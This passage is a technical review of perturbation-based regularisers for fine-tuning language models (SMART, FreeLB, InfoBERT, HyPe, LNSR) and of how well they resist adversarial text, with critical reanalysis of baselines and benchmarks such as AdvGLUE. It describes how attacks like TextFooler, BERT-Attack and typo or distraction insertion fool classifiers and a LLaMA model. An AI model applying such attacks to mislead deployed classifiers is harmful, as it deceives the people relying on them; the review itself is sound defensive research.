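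These gains are measured in iterations, and each regularised iteration takes longer. By the count used for R3F, a step with gradients through both passes takes twice as much computation as an ordinary step, so 3,300 regularised steps take as much as 6,600 ordinary ones. Without gradients through the extra pass, they would take as much as 4,400. The regulariser therefore saves little or no computation on modular addition.

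The gain is larger in the language experiment. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, the regularised model reached 70% accuracy at predicting the next token after 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000, which is about half the computation if each iteration takes twice as much. But the model had four layers, hidden states of 30 numbers, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples. Full-size models reach far lower accuracy on ordinary text, so the tiny vocabulary probably made the task much easier. Haris and colleagues also tried many values of $\rho$ and $\gamma$, and they do not report how much the results varied across random seeds for any of these tasks.

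The method's benefit on modular addition is surprising. With the paper's $\rho=0.25$, each token survives with probability 0.625, so both numbers survive only 39% of the time. In most of the remaining cases the correct sum changes, but the regulariser still rewards the model for repeating its old answer. Parity has the same conflict. Without the regulariser, a transformer learning parity started out very stable and became less stable as it approached the true rule. Its stability began to fall before the validation loss did. Perhaps the benefit comes from the reward for confidence, which could be tested by replacing the regulariser's sum with a KL penalty.

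All these models started from random weights. The researchers measured how quickly the models learned but not how accurate they were on misspelt or adversarially altered text, so the only benefit shown is a faster rise in accuracy on clean text.

### When stable functions are the wrong ones

A preference for stable functions can also stop a model from learning the right rule. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits. They computed each label from the clean string, then flipped each bit with probability $p$ and showed the model only the corrupted string. After training, they tested the model on clean strings.

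Training on noisy inputs can favor a rule that does worse on clean data. For example, suppose the label is 1 only when two bits are both 1, and noise flips each bit with probability $p=0.3$. When both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both were originally 1 is $0.7^2=0.49$, so 0 is the better guess, as it is for every other input. The best predictor for the noisy data always answers 0 and has an error of 25%, while the true rule has an error of 25.5%. On clean data, the true rule makes no errors, but always answering 0 is still wrong 25% of the time.

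When the two errors are this close, a model's built-in biases can determine which rule it learns. Earlier studies found that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, meaning that flipping one bit rarely changes the answer. Peters and colleagues prove that, for large random functions, the best predictor for noisy data is on average less sensitive than the true function. For $n$ bits, the true function has an average sensitivity of $n/2$, while their formula gives the best predictor $0.43n$ at $p=0.1$ and $0.24n$ at $p=0.3$.

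This effect does not appear in some common test problems, such as parity and the majority vote of an odd number of bits, because the true rule is also the best predictor for noisy data. Transformers learned both rules well. On majority votes with modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. On 3,200 random functions of a few bits, however, transformers usually failed on clean data even though they did nearly as well as possible on noisy data.

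Those failures could have happened because the wrong rule fitted the noisy data better. To isolate the effect of the preference, the researchers built a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive one had almost the same error on noisy data. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity led them to learn the true rule, but only when the term's weight was within a narrow range. (The abstract says this term penalizes high sensitivity, but the formula in the paper does the reverse.) For majority votes of four bits at $p=0.32$, the extra term usually failed because the wrong rule was much more accurate on noisy data.

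Stability penalties push in the opposite direction from the term that helped, but that doesn't make them harmful in ordinary use. SMART, LNSR, RAPT and NoiseFiT all keep a loss on clean text, which gives the true rule an advantage it lacked in these experiments. HyPe trains only on noisy states, but its noise is tiny. Peters and colleagues also found that at flip rates below about 10%, the true rule usually predicted noisy data best too, and they note that natural text may contain less noise than that.

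The risk is greatest for tasks such as arithmetic, where changing one token changes the answer and the training text has many errors. Haris and colleagues' parity experiment doesn't cover this case because it flips training labels and leaves the inputs intact.

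## Tests against adversarial text

An attacker trying to fool a text classifier can misspell a word, swap in a synonym or add a distracting sentence, but can't change the embeddings directly. Training against small vector changes may still help with altered text, and several groups have tested whether it does.

### How far a word swap moves an embedding

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, lies from its nearest neighbour. It defined distance as the largest difference in any coordinate, which is also how SMART measures its radius. The closest pair of tokens was 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.106.

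SMART trains against changes within a radius of 0.00001. The closest possible swap is 3,000 times as large as that radius, and the median one is 10,600 times as large. A synonym often lies even further away, because it isn't always the nearest neighbour. Larger models have their own embedding scales, but those would have to be thousands of times smaller for a swap to fall within SMART's radius.

Suppose the most harmful change to one token within SMART's radius lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.8999. SMART's formula then gives a penalty of about 0.0000001, so training has almost nothing left to correct. If the probability kept falling at that rate, a change 3,000 times as large in the same direction would lower it to 0.6, and a change of the median size would flip the label. Few synonyms lie in the most harmful direction, but an attacker can try dozens of replacements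 for each word and keep the most harmful one.

Training with larger noise isn't enough to protect against synonym swaps, because the direction of the noise matters too. RAPT's noise is about three-quarters as long as the hidden state, but in 1,024 dimensions only about one thirty-second of a random vector's length points towards any particular synonym. A swap also makes a large change to a single token, unlike most noise training, which spreads small changes across all of them.

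Zhang and colleagues also certified that, for 95 of 100 texts, no change of up to 0.002 per coordinate would alter a BERT-tiny sentiment classifier's prediction, although the calculation relies partly on a sampled error estimate. The 0.002 limit is 200 times SMART's radius but only a fifteenth of the distance between the two closest tokens.

### FreeLB

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2019) presented what became the most widely tested method of training on worst-case embedding perturbations.

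1. Add a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ to the embeddings $X$ of the whole text.
2. Run the model and compute the task loss with the correct label $y$. Backpropagate it to both the weights and the embeddings.
3. Store the gradient for the weights. Move the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shorten it if its total length exceeds $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has made $K$ passes, then update the weights once with the average of the stored gradients.

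This approximately minimises

$$\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta_t\in I_t}\;\ell\big(f(X+\delta_t),y\big),$$

where $I_t$ is the set of perturbations within the radius that $t$ steps can reach. Unlike SMART, FreeLB has no consistency penalty and no separate clean pass. It uses every pass of the search to train the weights as well, so with two or three passes it takes two to three times as much computation as plain fine-tuning. The researchers keep the same dropout mask in all the passes, since otherwise each step would search for the weakness of a slightly different network.

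The RoBERTa-large experiments limit the length of the perturbation over the whole text to $\epsilon$, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.6 across eight GLUE tasks. On MNLI, where $\epsilon=0.2$, a text of 128 tokens has 131,072 coordinates, so this allows an average change of about 0.00055 per coordinate. That is 55 times SMART's radius, but far below the distances between BERT-tiny's tokens.

The search also explores a smaller region than the radius suggests. In the published algorithm, the random start typically has a length of $\epsilon/\sqrt3$, or 0.115 on MNLI. The first of the two passes uses only this random noise, and the second adds one gradient step of length 0.1. The two parts are nearly at right angles, so their combined length is about 0.15 and never reaches the limit of 0.2. On six of the eight tasks, the random part of the final perturbation is longer than the part that comes from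 the search.

Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than security. The median score of RoBERTa-large over five seeds rose from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA and from 85.6 to 88.1 on RTE. They also measured how much the loss could increase near examples that all the compared models classified correctly. FreeLB reduced the median increase from 0.0006 to 0.0001 on CoLA and from 0.010 to 0.004 on MRPC. FreeLB therefore makes the model smoother, although the plain model was already very stable around the typical example.

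The FreeLB paper argues that an adversary who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only alter text. This is true if the adversary can move an embedding anywhere, because it can then make any word swap. But FreeLB only moves embeddings within a small radius during training, which excludes most or all of those swaps.

### InfoBERT and texts aimed at another model

InfoBERT, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds two terms to the training loss based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. One term reduces the information that each word's vector carries about the word. The other increases the information that the sentence vector shares with words of middling importance, ranked by gradient size. It uses these words because those with the largest gradients are the easiest to attack, and those with the smallest, such as stopwords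 and punctuation, contribute little to the task. InfoBERT works with ordinary training or on top of FreeLB.

The researchers tested the training method with TextFooler, a program that finds the words a prediction depends on most and replaces them with words that have similar embeddings. They ran TextFooler on plain BERT-large and plain RoBERTa-large, using 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, then gave the altered texts to other models.

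| Test texts | BERT | BERT with FreeLB | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered SNLI | 91.3 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Altered to fool BERT | 0.0 | 46.6 | 56.6 | 60.4 |
| Altered to fool RoBERTa | 44.9 | 50.5 | 19.4 | 41.2 |

The jump from 0 to 46.6 overstates the gain in robustness because TextFooler chose those texts for being ones that plain BERT gets wrong. Almost any other model would do better on them, including plain RoBERTa, which scores 56.6. On texts aimed at the other kind of model, which are a fairer test, FreeLB adds 5.6 points for BERT and 3.8 for RoBERTa. InfoBERT's terms add another 2 to 4 points to FreeLB's scores on the altered texts. The experiment did not include direct attacks on the FreeLB or InfoBERT models.

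Both methods also helped with distracting sentences. Adding a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages lowered RoBERTa-large's F1 score from 93.5 to 72.9. FreeLB raised the score on these altered passages to 76.3. InfoBERT alone raised it to 78.5 and took half to two-thirds of FreeLB's training time.

### How people checked AdvGLUE

Automatic attacks often change the meaning of a text, which makes the original label wrong. Wang and colleagues built the AdvGLUE benchmark in 2021 to exclude such cases. They altered texts from the development sets of five GLUE tasks, using typos ("foolish" became "fo01ish"), several kinds of word replacement, and paraphrases with a different sentence structure. They also added distractions, such as random web addresses or the phrase "and true is true" repeated five times. A smaller share of the examples were written by people, and some of these come from ANLI.

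The researchers attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an automatically altered text only if it fooled all three. For word-level attacks, they also required that at most 15% of the words had changed. Five paid annotators then labelled each text, and it stayed in the benchmark if at least four chose the original label.

About 90% of the generated texts failed these checks. On the sentiment task SST-2, the average attack success rate fell from 63% to 6% when the researchers counted only texts that passed. This drop overstates how many texts had changed in meaning, because it also includes texts that fooled one model but not the other two.

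Annotators scored 85% to 92% on the final questions, depending on the task. The score compares one annotator's answer with the majority's, and because four out of five annotators had to agree on each question, it was bound to be about 80% or more. The scores still confirm that the questions have reasonably clear answers.

### AdvGLUE scores

Wang and colleagues averaged the scores on the five tasks. The last column below leaves out RTE, which has only 304 of the 4,978 test questions but counts for a fifth of the average.

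| Model | GLUE (clean) | AdvGLUE | Difference | AdvGLUE without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 | 32.0 |
| BERT-large with SMART | 85.7 | 30.3 | 55.4 | 28.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| RoBERTa-large with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-large with FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 | 41.8 | 47.6 |
| RoBERTa-large with InfoBERT | 89.1 | 46.0 | 43.0 | 47.7 |
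| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 | 56.3 |

The AdvGLUE paper describes SMART and FreeLB as particularly helpful for RoBERTa but calls the improvement from robust training only incremental. Even "incremental" overstates the results. SMART gains 3.5 points with RoBERTa (the paper's text gives 3.71) but loses 3.4 with BERT. FreeLB gains 0.3 points, less than it gains on clean text. InfoBERT scores lower on both benchmarks, even though the researchers reported the best of several settings.

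SMART's gain over plain RoBERTa depends on RTE, where it raises the score from 45.4 to 70.4. When RTE is excluded, all three methods score below plain RoBERTa. SMART correctly classifies 76 more RTE examples than plain RoBERTa, but about 108 fewer SST-2 examples.

The jump on RTE may have little to do with perturbations. For their GLUE test submissions, Zhu and colleagues started the RTE model from one already fine-tuned on MNLI, which covers nearly the same task. The AdvGLUE results came from models trained with each method's official scripts. If those scripts included this step and the script for plain RoBERTa did not, the extra training data could explain much of the difference.

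FreeLB scores 3 to 8 points below plain RoBERTa on four of the five kinds of word-level change, including typos and synonyms. But on human-written questions that test negation and the order of events, it scores 66.9, compared with 37.8 for plain RoBERTa. If FreeLB worked by making the model tolerate small changes to words, its results should show the opposite pattern.

Replacing RoBERTa with DeBERTa, without any robust training, raised the AdvGLUE score by 10.7 points, three times as much as SMART did. The comparison may favour DeBERTa a little, because the altered texts had to fool BERT and RoBERTa but did not have to fool DeBERTa.

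HyPe's developers also reported gains on AdvGLUE, but the scores for their plain and noise-trained models probably come from different sets of questions. In 2023, *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* introduced CreAT, which applies worst-case training to the encoder's hidden states instead of only to the final output. CreAT raised the best AdvGLUE score from 59.1 to 61.1.

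### FreeLB++ and larger perturbations

AdvGLUE uses a fixed set of texts. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) instead ran the attacks anew on each trained model, which is a harder test because the attacker can look for that model's own weaknesses. They fine-tuned BERT to sort news articles by topic (AG News) and to judge the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), using ten existing defences and one of their own.

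Every attack had the same limits. It could try up to 50 replacements per word and change up to 30% of the words in a news article, or 10% in the much longer film reviews. Each attack could query the target model at most 50 times per word of text, and a separate model had to rate the new text as similar enough to the original. The defenders did not know which synonyms the attackers would use.

The table gives clean accuracy and attack success. Attack success is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after an attack alters them, so lower is better for the defender. TextBugger mixes typos with word replacements, and BERT-Attack uses a BERT model to find replacement words that fit the context.

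| Training | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 94.5 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 92.1 | 88.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Adding attacked texts to the training data | 94.4 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 92.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 93.0 | 68.3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
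| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 55.3 | 92.0 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| SAFER (averages over random synonym swaps) | 94.3 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 58.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 |
| RanMASK (averages over random masking) | 91.7 | 58.7 | 50.9 | 46.1 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 79.2 | 58.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 46.0 | 41.4 | 56.2 | 93.2 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 56.9 |

FreeLB lowered attack success in all six tests without reducing clean accuracy. FreeLB++, the researchers' own variant, removes the limit on the perturbation's length and takes more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB). It did best in five of the six tests and had the highest clean accuracy on IMDB. In the sixth, BERT-Attack on AG News, several methods did better, including RanMASK and ordinary FreeLB. Each rate comes from attacks on 1,000 texts, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance, but the main gains are far larger.

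Li and colleagues varied the perturbation radius on AG News to isolate its effect. They used both FreeLB and PGD, an older method that takes the same steps but trains only on the final perturbation. The table shows accuracy under attack, so here higher is better.

| Radius | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
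| 0.1 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Against TextFooler, both methods improved greatly as the radius grew. A radius of 1 gave the same results as no limit, because the steps never took the perturbation that far. Beyond that radius, only more or longer steps can enlarge the perturbation, because $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ move it at most $t\alpha$. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 10 for PGD and 30 for FreeLB++.

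This is the best evidence that training on perturbed vectors can protect against changed words, and it implies that the usual perturbations are too small. It doesn't support SMART, R3F or HyPe at their published settings, since even the smallest radius in the table allows longer perturbations than SMART's, which are about 0.003 long for a typical text. Larger perturbations didn't help FreeLB against BERT-Attack.

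Part of FreeLB++'s lead over FreeLB may come from a weak baseline. Li and colleagues give 0.01 as FreeLB's usual radius, but Zhu and colleagues used 0.15 to 0.6 on the eight main GLUE tasks and 0.01 only on a ninth. In the main comparison, FreeLB scored 31.6 against TextFooler, close to the 30.5 it scored with a radius of 0.01.

The experiments also show that a defence can easily appear stronger than it is. SAFER classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and normally averages their scores. When it instead took a vote among their predicted labels, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. TextFooler uses small changes in the score to choose its next word, and a vote hides most of those changes. An attack that didn't need the scores might do much better.

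### A later test with different results

*SemRoDe* (2024) retested FreeLB++ and InfoBERT under similar attack limits, but on short film reviews. The table shows BERT's accuracy under four attacks. PWWS takes its replacement words from the dictionary WordNet.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 86.0 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
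| FreeLB++ | 84.2 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| InfoBERT | 82.6 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| SemRoDe | 85.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 | 3.4 |

FreeLB++ helped a little against PWWS and hardly at all against the other attacks, and it lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. It did somewhat better with RoBERTa, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 12.0 to 20.0. The large gains Li and colleagues found therefore depend on the dataset or the settings. The best number of steps differed between their two datasets, and too many steps can do harm.

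SemRoDe illustrates this with a news story about Tiger Woods. After about 30 large steps, the tokens closest to the perturbed embeddings of "Already lost out on the majors" were "strong lost partners love the majors". The perturbations had moved some embeddings close to other words, but those words weren't synonyms of the originals.

Their own method starts from real word swaps, made by running an attack such as TextFooler on a tenth of the training texts. It then penalises the difference between the distributions of hidden features for clean and altered texts, instead of matching each text with its altered copy. The version in the table was trained only on TextFooler's swaps but also improved accuracy under the other three attacks. Simply adding TextFooler's texts to the training data lowered accuracy under TextFooler to 11.8.

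The choice of distance also mattered. When plain Euclidean distance replaced the comparison between distributions, accuracy under TextFooler was 8.0, worse than with no defence. A penalty that pulls hidden states together can therefore fail even when the disturbance is realistic.

Low accuracy under any of these attacks doesn't necessarily mean that a model is fragile. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT and estimated that 96% to 99% of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing. If a review's meaning has changed, a model that keeps its old answer is scored as robust, even though a careful reader would change theirs. Hauser and colleagues also reduced the attacks' success rate to below 5% by training on similar data and adding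 a processing step after training.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent defences are tested against much the same attacks as earlier ones. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its method with eleven others on BERT, using the TextFooler attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rank search results or score chatbot answers, and examines whether training against one family of attacks protects against another. Its attacks include inserting passages as well as editing words.

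In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (June 2026), Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues tested FreeLB on LLaMA-3 8B, a text generator much larger than BERT. They used four sets of questions, covering fact checking (FEVER), combining several facts (HotpotQA), common sense (CSQA) and social situations (SIQA). They kept FreeLB's original range of radii, with three steps, and attacked the questions with typos, TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS.

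They also tested a defence that changes the hidden states directly, based on *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025). For each text, the program finds the direction $v$ in which the tokens' hidden states vary most and removes it:

$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv)v^\top.$$

The idea is that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, which often reflect frequent words and common sentence structures.

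| Questions | No defence: clean | Attacked | FreeLB: clean | Attacked | Direction removed: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8 | 24.5 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| HotpotQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 43.8 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| CSQA | 68.1 | 48.0 | 74.1 | 22.1 | 78.6 | 70.5 |
| SIQA | 52.6 | 40.6 | 82.1 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 75.5 |

FreeLB helped greatly on two datasets and hurt performance on the other two. On CSQA it scored higher than the undefended model on clean questions, but under attack its score fell to 22.1%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to a mismatch between training, which uses continuous perturbations, and testing, which changes tokens.

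There are also reasons to be cautious about the gains. FreeLB added almost 30 points for LLaMA on clean SIQA questions, far more than the few points it added for RoBERTa, so the two LLaMA models may differ in more than the perturbations. The undefended model also did better on attacked HotpotQA questions than on clean ones, which is hard to explain if the attacks worked as intended. Removing the dominant direction gave much steadier results, but its baseline has the same problems.

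The full hybrid system combines this method with two others that can refuse to answer, one when the model's first predicted token is too uncertain and the other when the model's output expresses uncertainty. A small network chooses among the three for each question. The system refused 96.8% of attacked SIQA questions and answered 94.1% of the rest correctly. It therefore answered about 3% of all attacked questions correctly, compared with 40.6% for the undefended model. It refused only 0.3% of clean questions, so it is very good at detecting these alterations. This is useful against an attacker, but someone who had just made a few typos would usually get no answer.

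## How much of the accuracy gain comes from the regulariser

Each accuracy gain reported for these methods is the method's score minus the baseline's, so a weak baseline raises the gain just as much as a good method does.

### SMART with parts removed

Jiang and colleagues removed SMART's smoothness penalty and proximal term in turn to see what each contributes. The table gives development scores for BERT-base.

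| Version | RTE | MRPC (F1) | QNLI | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT-base | 63.5 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
| SMART | 71.2 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 70.8 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 84.8 |
| SMART without the proximal term | 71.2 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 85.4 |

On RTE, removing the penalty lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of 277, and removing the proximal term doesn't change it. So the proximal term alone gains 7.3 points over the baseline, and the penalty alone gains 7.7, the same as both together. Perhaps either one is enough to fix whatever was wrong with the baseline. Or perhaps all three SMART runs had some other advantage over it, such as longer training or a better learning rate. A run with SMART's exact settings and both components switched off would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

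On MNLI, by contrast, removing the penalty lowers accuracy by 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained, or about 80 sentence pairs, and removing the proximal term lowers it by 0.2. The two losses add up to nearly the whole gain, as expected if each component contributes separately.

In Jiang and colleagues' ablation, removing SMART's penalty loses about 70% of the gain on the two large tasks in the table, but only 22% on MRPC and 5% on RTE, which are smaller. This suggests that the penalty itself helps more on large datasets, although they conclude that SMART helps more on small ones because it prevents overfitting.

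The RTE gain is also smaller when training starts from a better model. Starting from MT-DNN, a version of BERT already trained on several tasks, plain fine-tuning scored 79.1 and SMART scored 80.2, a gain of 1.1 points, or about three questions.

### A rerun with a stronger baseline

Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues, who developed RAPT, trained both plain BERT-base and SMART themselves and averaged each over five seeds. On RTE, plain fine-tuning scored 69.3 and SMART 70.8, a gain of 1.5 points compared with 7.7 in the original SMART paper. Nearly all of the difference comes from their baseline, which is 5.8 points higher than the original, while their SMART score is 0.4 points lower.

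The other small tasks follow the same pattern.

| Task | SMART's gain, original paper | SMART's gain, rerun | Rerun baseline compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.7 | 1.5 | +5.8 |
| CoLA | 4.4 | 0.3 | +3.6 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 3.6 | −0.5 | +2.8 |
| STS-B (Pearson) | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI, matched | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 1.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| QNLI | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
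| QQP (accuracy) | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The average gain falls from 4.1 points to 0.4 on the four small tasks, but only from 0.8 to 0.6 on the five large test sets. The RAPT team had less reason to tune SMART than its developers did, which may explain part of the drop, but SMART's scores on the small tasks fell by only 0.5 points on average.

Jiang and colleagues compared their baseline with the scores in the original BERT paper and report that it does slightly better, for example 84.5 against 84.4 on MNLI. But the BERT paper gave no development scores for RTE or CoLA, the two tasks with the largest gains, so for those tasks they had no published score to compare with.

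The rerun doesn't explain why the original baseline was so low, but its result fits SMART's ablation well. With the penalty removed, SMART scored 70.8 on RTE, only 1.5 points above the plain model in the rerun. Both teams trained for up to six passes through the data and built on the same MT-DNN code, so a well-trained plain model may score about 70.

### Failed runs and how to avoid them

Weak baselines with BERT-large have a better-understood cause. Many fine-tuning runs on small datasets fail completely, and in 2020 two groups traced these failures to the optimiser and to short training.

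The optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by $\alpha\,m/\sqrt{v}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. With the usual settings, $m$ catches up within tens of updates, while $v$ needs thousands, so dividing by $\sqrt v$ makes the early steps too large. Standard Adam corrects for this by using the learning rate

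$$\alpha_t=\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}},\qquad \beta_1=0.9,\quad \beta_2=0.999,$$

at update $t$. BERT's developers left this correction out, and many software libraries copied them.

On RTE, three epochs with a batch size of 32 take 234 updates, and the learning rate usually peaks after the first 23. Uncorrected steps are about six times too large at that peak and still 2.2 times too large at the end of training. On MNLI, the learning rate peaks after about 3,700 updates, when the error is only 1%. Omitting the correction therefore hurts results on small tasks but not on large ones.

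Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. Without Adam's bias correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. On the full MNLI data, the correction neither helped nor hurt.

Mosbach and colleagues found that in failed runs, almost no gradient reached the lower layers and the training loss stayed near its starting value. They also tested whether small datasets cause the failures, and found that stability depends on the number of updates instead. With 1,000 training examples and three passes, many more runs failed, but nearly all of the failures disappeared when they trained on the same examples for as many updates as the full dataset would take.

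Their recipe adds the correction and trains for 20 passes instead of three. The table gives averages over 25 seeds, with the best single run in brackets.

| BERT-large | RTE | MRPC (F1) | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes, no correction | 50.9 (67.5) | 84.0 (91.2) | 45.6 (64.6) |
| Mixout, a regulariser | 65.3 (74.4) | 87.8 (91.8) | 51.9 (64.0) |
| 20 passes with correction | 67.3 (71.1) | 90.3 (91.7) | 62.1 (65.3) |

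The averages rise by 6 to 17 points, but the best runs on MRPC and CoLA improve by less than a point, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding failed runs. The recipe also has a higher average on all three tasks than Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pre-trained values during training.

These experiments also weaken the overfitting argument for noise training. Mosbach and colleagues trained 450 models on RTE with various settings, and accuracy on the development set did not fall even when training loss was as low as 0.00001.

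### What the simple fixes recover

Zhang and colleagues kept the correction on and also tried training for longer and resetting the top one to six layers to random weights before fine-tuning. They used 20 seeds and kept half of each development set as a test set, which leaves only about 138 questions for RTE.

| BERT-large with correction | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 69.5 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
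| Longer training | 72.3 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 62.4 |
| Top layers reset, three passes | 72.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 63.9 |
| Both | 73.1 | 91.0 | 89.9 | 61.9 |

Together, the two changes added 3.6 points on RTE and 0.9 on STS-B. LNSR, which penalises drift at every layer above the one where noise is injected, added 3.2 and 0.9 on the same tasks with BERT-large. On CoLA, longer training did not help and resetting layers added only 0.9 points, while LNSR added 1.8 or 2.8, depending on which of its two published baselines is right. CoLA is therefore the best evidence that LNSR provides a gain that better training doesn't.

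Zhang and colleagues then retested several older remedies with the correction on, and all of them helped less than their developers had reported. For instance, pulling the weights towards their pre-trained values raised the RTE score only from 69.5 to 69.6. Fine-tuning on MNLI beforehand raised it to 81.8, far more than any regulariser did. Zhang and colleagues did not test SMART, R3F or LNSR, so their results are only indirect evidence about noise penalties.

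The R3F paper allows a more direct comparison because its stronger baseline, Standard++, already includes the correction and longer training. For RoBERTa-large, Standard++ alone achieved 44% of R3F's gain over standard fine-tuning on RTE, 50% on CoLA and 69% on MRPC.

Short training may also explain much of HyPe's gain with little data. Using HyPe with 1,000 MNLI examples, Yuan and colleagues raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 60.9% to 79.9%. If they kept their usual three passes over the data in batches of 16, each run had only 189 updates. Zhang and colleagues raised BERT-large's accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5% with the same number of MNLI examples by training longer alone.

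### LNSR's baseline did not fail

Hua and colleagues state that they used Adam without the correction and trained for three passes, the recipe that produced so many failures elsewhere. Yet their plain BERT-large averaged 70.13 on RTE with a standard deviation of 1.84. A single run at 53% would have raised the standard deviation to about 3.5, so none of the 25 runs failed. With a failure rate of 48%, the chance of all 25 succeeding is less than one in ten million.

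Their setup must have differed in some way. They started from a version of BERT-large pre-trained with whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together, and this version may be easier to fine-tune. The correction may also have been on after all. They used Hugging Face's version of Adam, and Zhang and colleagues note that the corrected version became the library's default in July 2019.

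LNSR's gains don't come from preventing failed runs, but they could still come from training the plain baseline too briefly. Hua and colleagues tested this by adding a fourth pass to plain fine-tuning, which changed its scores by +0.56 on RTE, +0.58 on MRPC, −0.87 on CoLA and −0.09 on STS-B. They conclude that longer training has limited benefit, but one extra pass is a weak test. An LNSR step takes about twice the computation of a plain one, so plain fine-tuning could run for about six passes with the same computation, and Mosbach and colleagues used 20.

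### Does noise help without a penalty?

Hua and colleagues also injected noise and trained on the ordinary loss alone. RTE rose from 70.13 to 70.62, about one standard error, and MRPC rose by 0.38. STS-B fell by 0.04, and CoLA fell by 1.38 or 0.36, again depending on the baseline. They concluded that noise without a constraint on the outputs may not be enough. Yet HyPe, which seems to use the same idea, gained an average of 1.60 points on the same four tasks.

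The two experiments have little in common beyond the tasks.

| | Noise-only test, Hua and colleagues | HyPe, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise enters | Output of one layer | Input of every layer |
| Size of the noise | Not stated for this test | 0.00001 or 0.0001 per coordinate |
| Dropout in the noisy runs | On, under BERT's standard settings | Off |
| Starting model | Uncased, whole-word masking | Cased |
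| Updates on RTE | 234 | 468 |
| Tuning | One learning rate | Best of four learning rates and two noise sizes |
| Seeds | 25 | 3 |
| Average change | About zero | +1.60 |

Noise size is an unlikely explanation. If Hua and colleagues used about the same 5% noise here as in their 2022 paper, their noise was hundreds or thousands of times larger than HyPe's and still had almost no effect.

Tuning explains a little: choosing the better noise size for each task added about 0.2 points to HyPe's gain.

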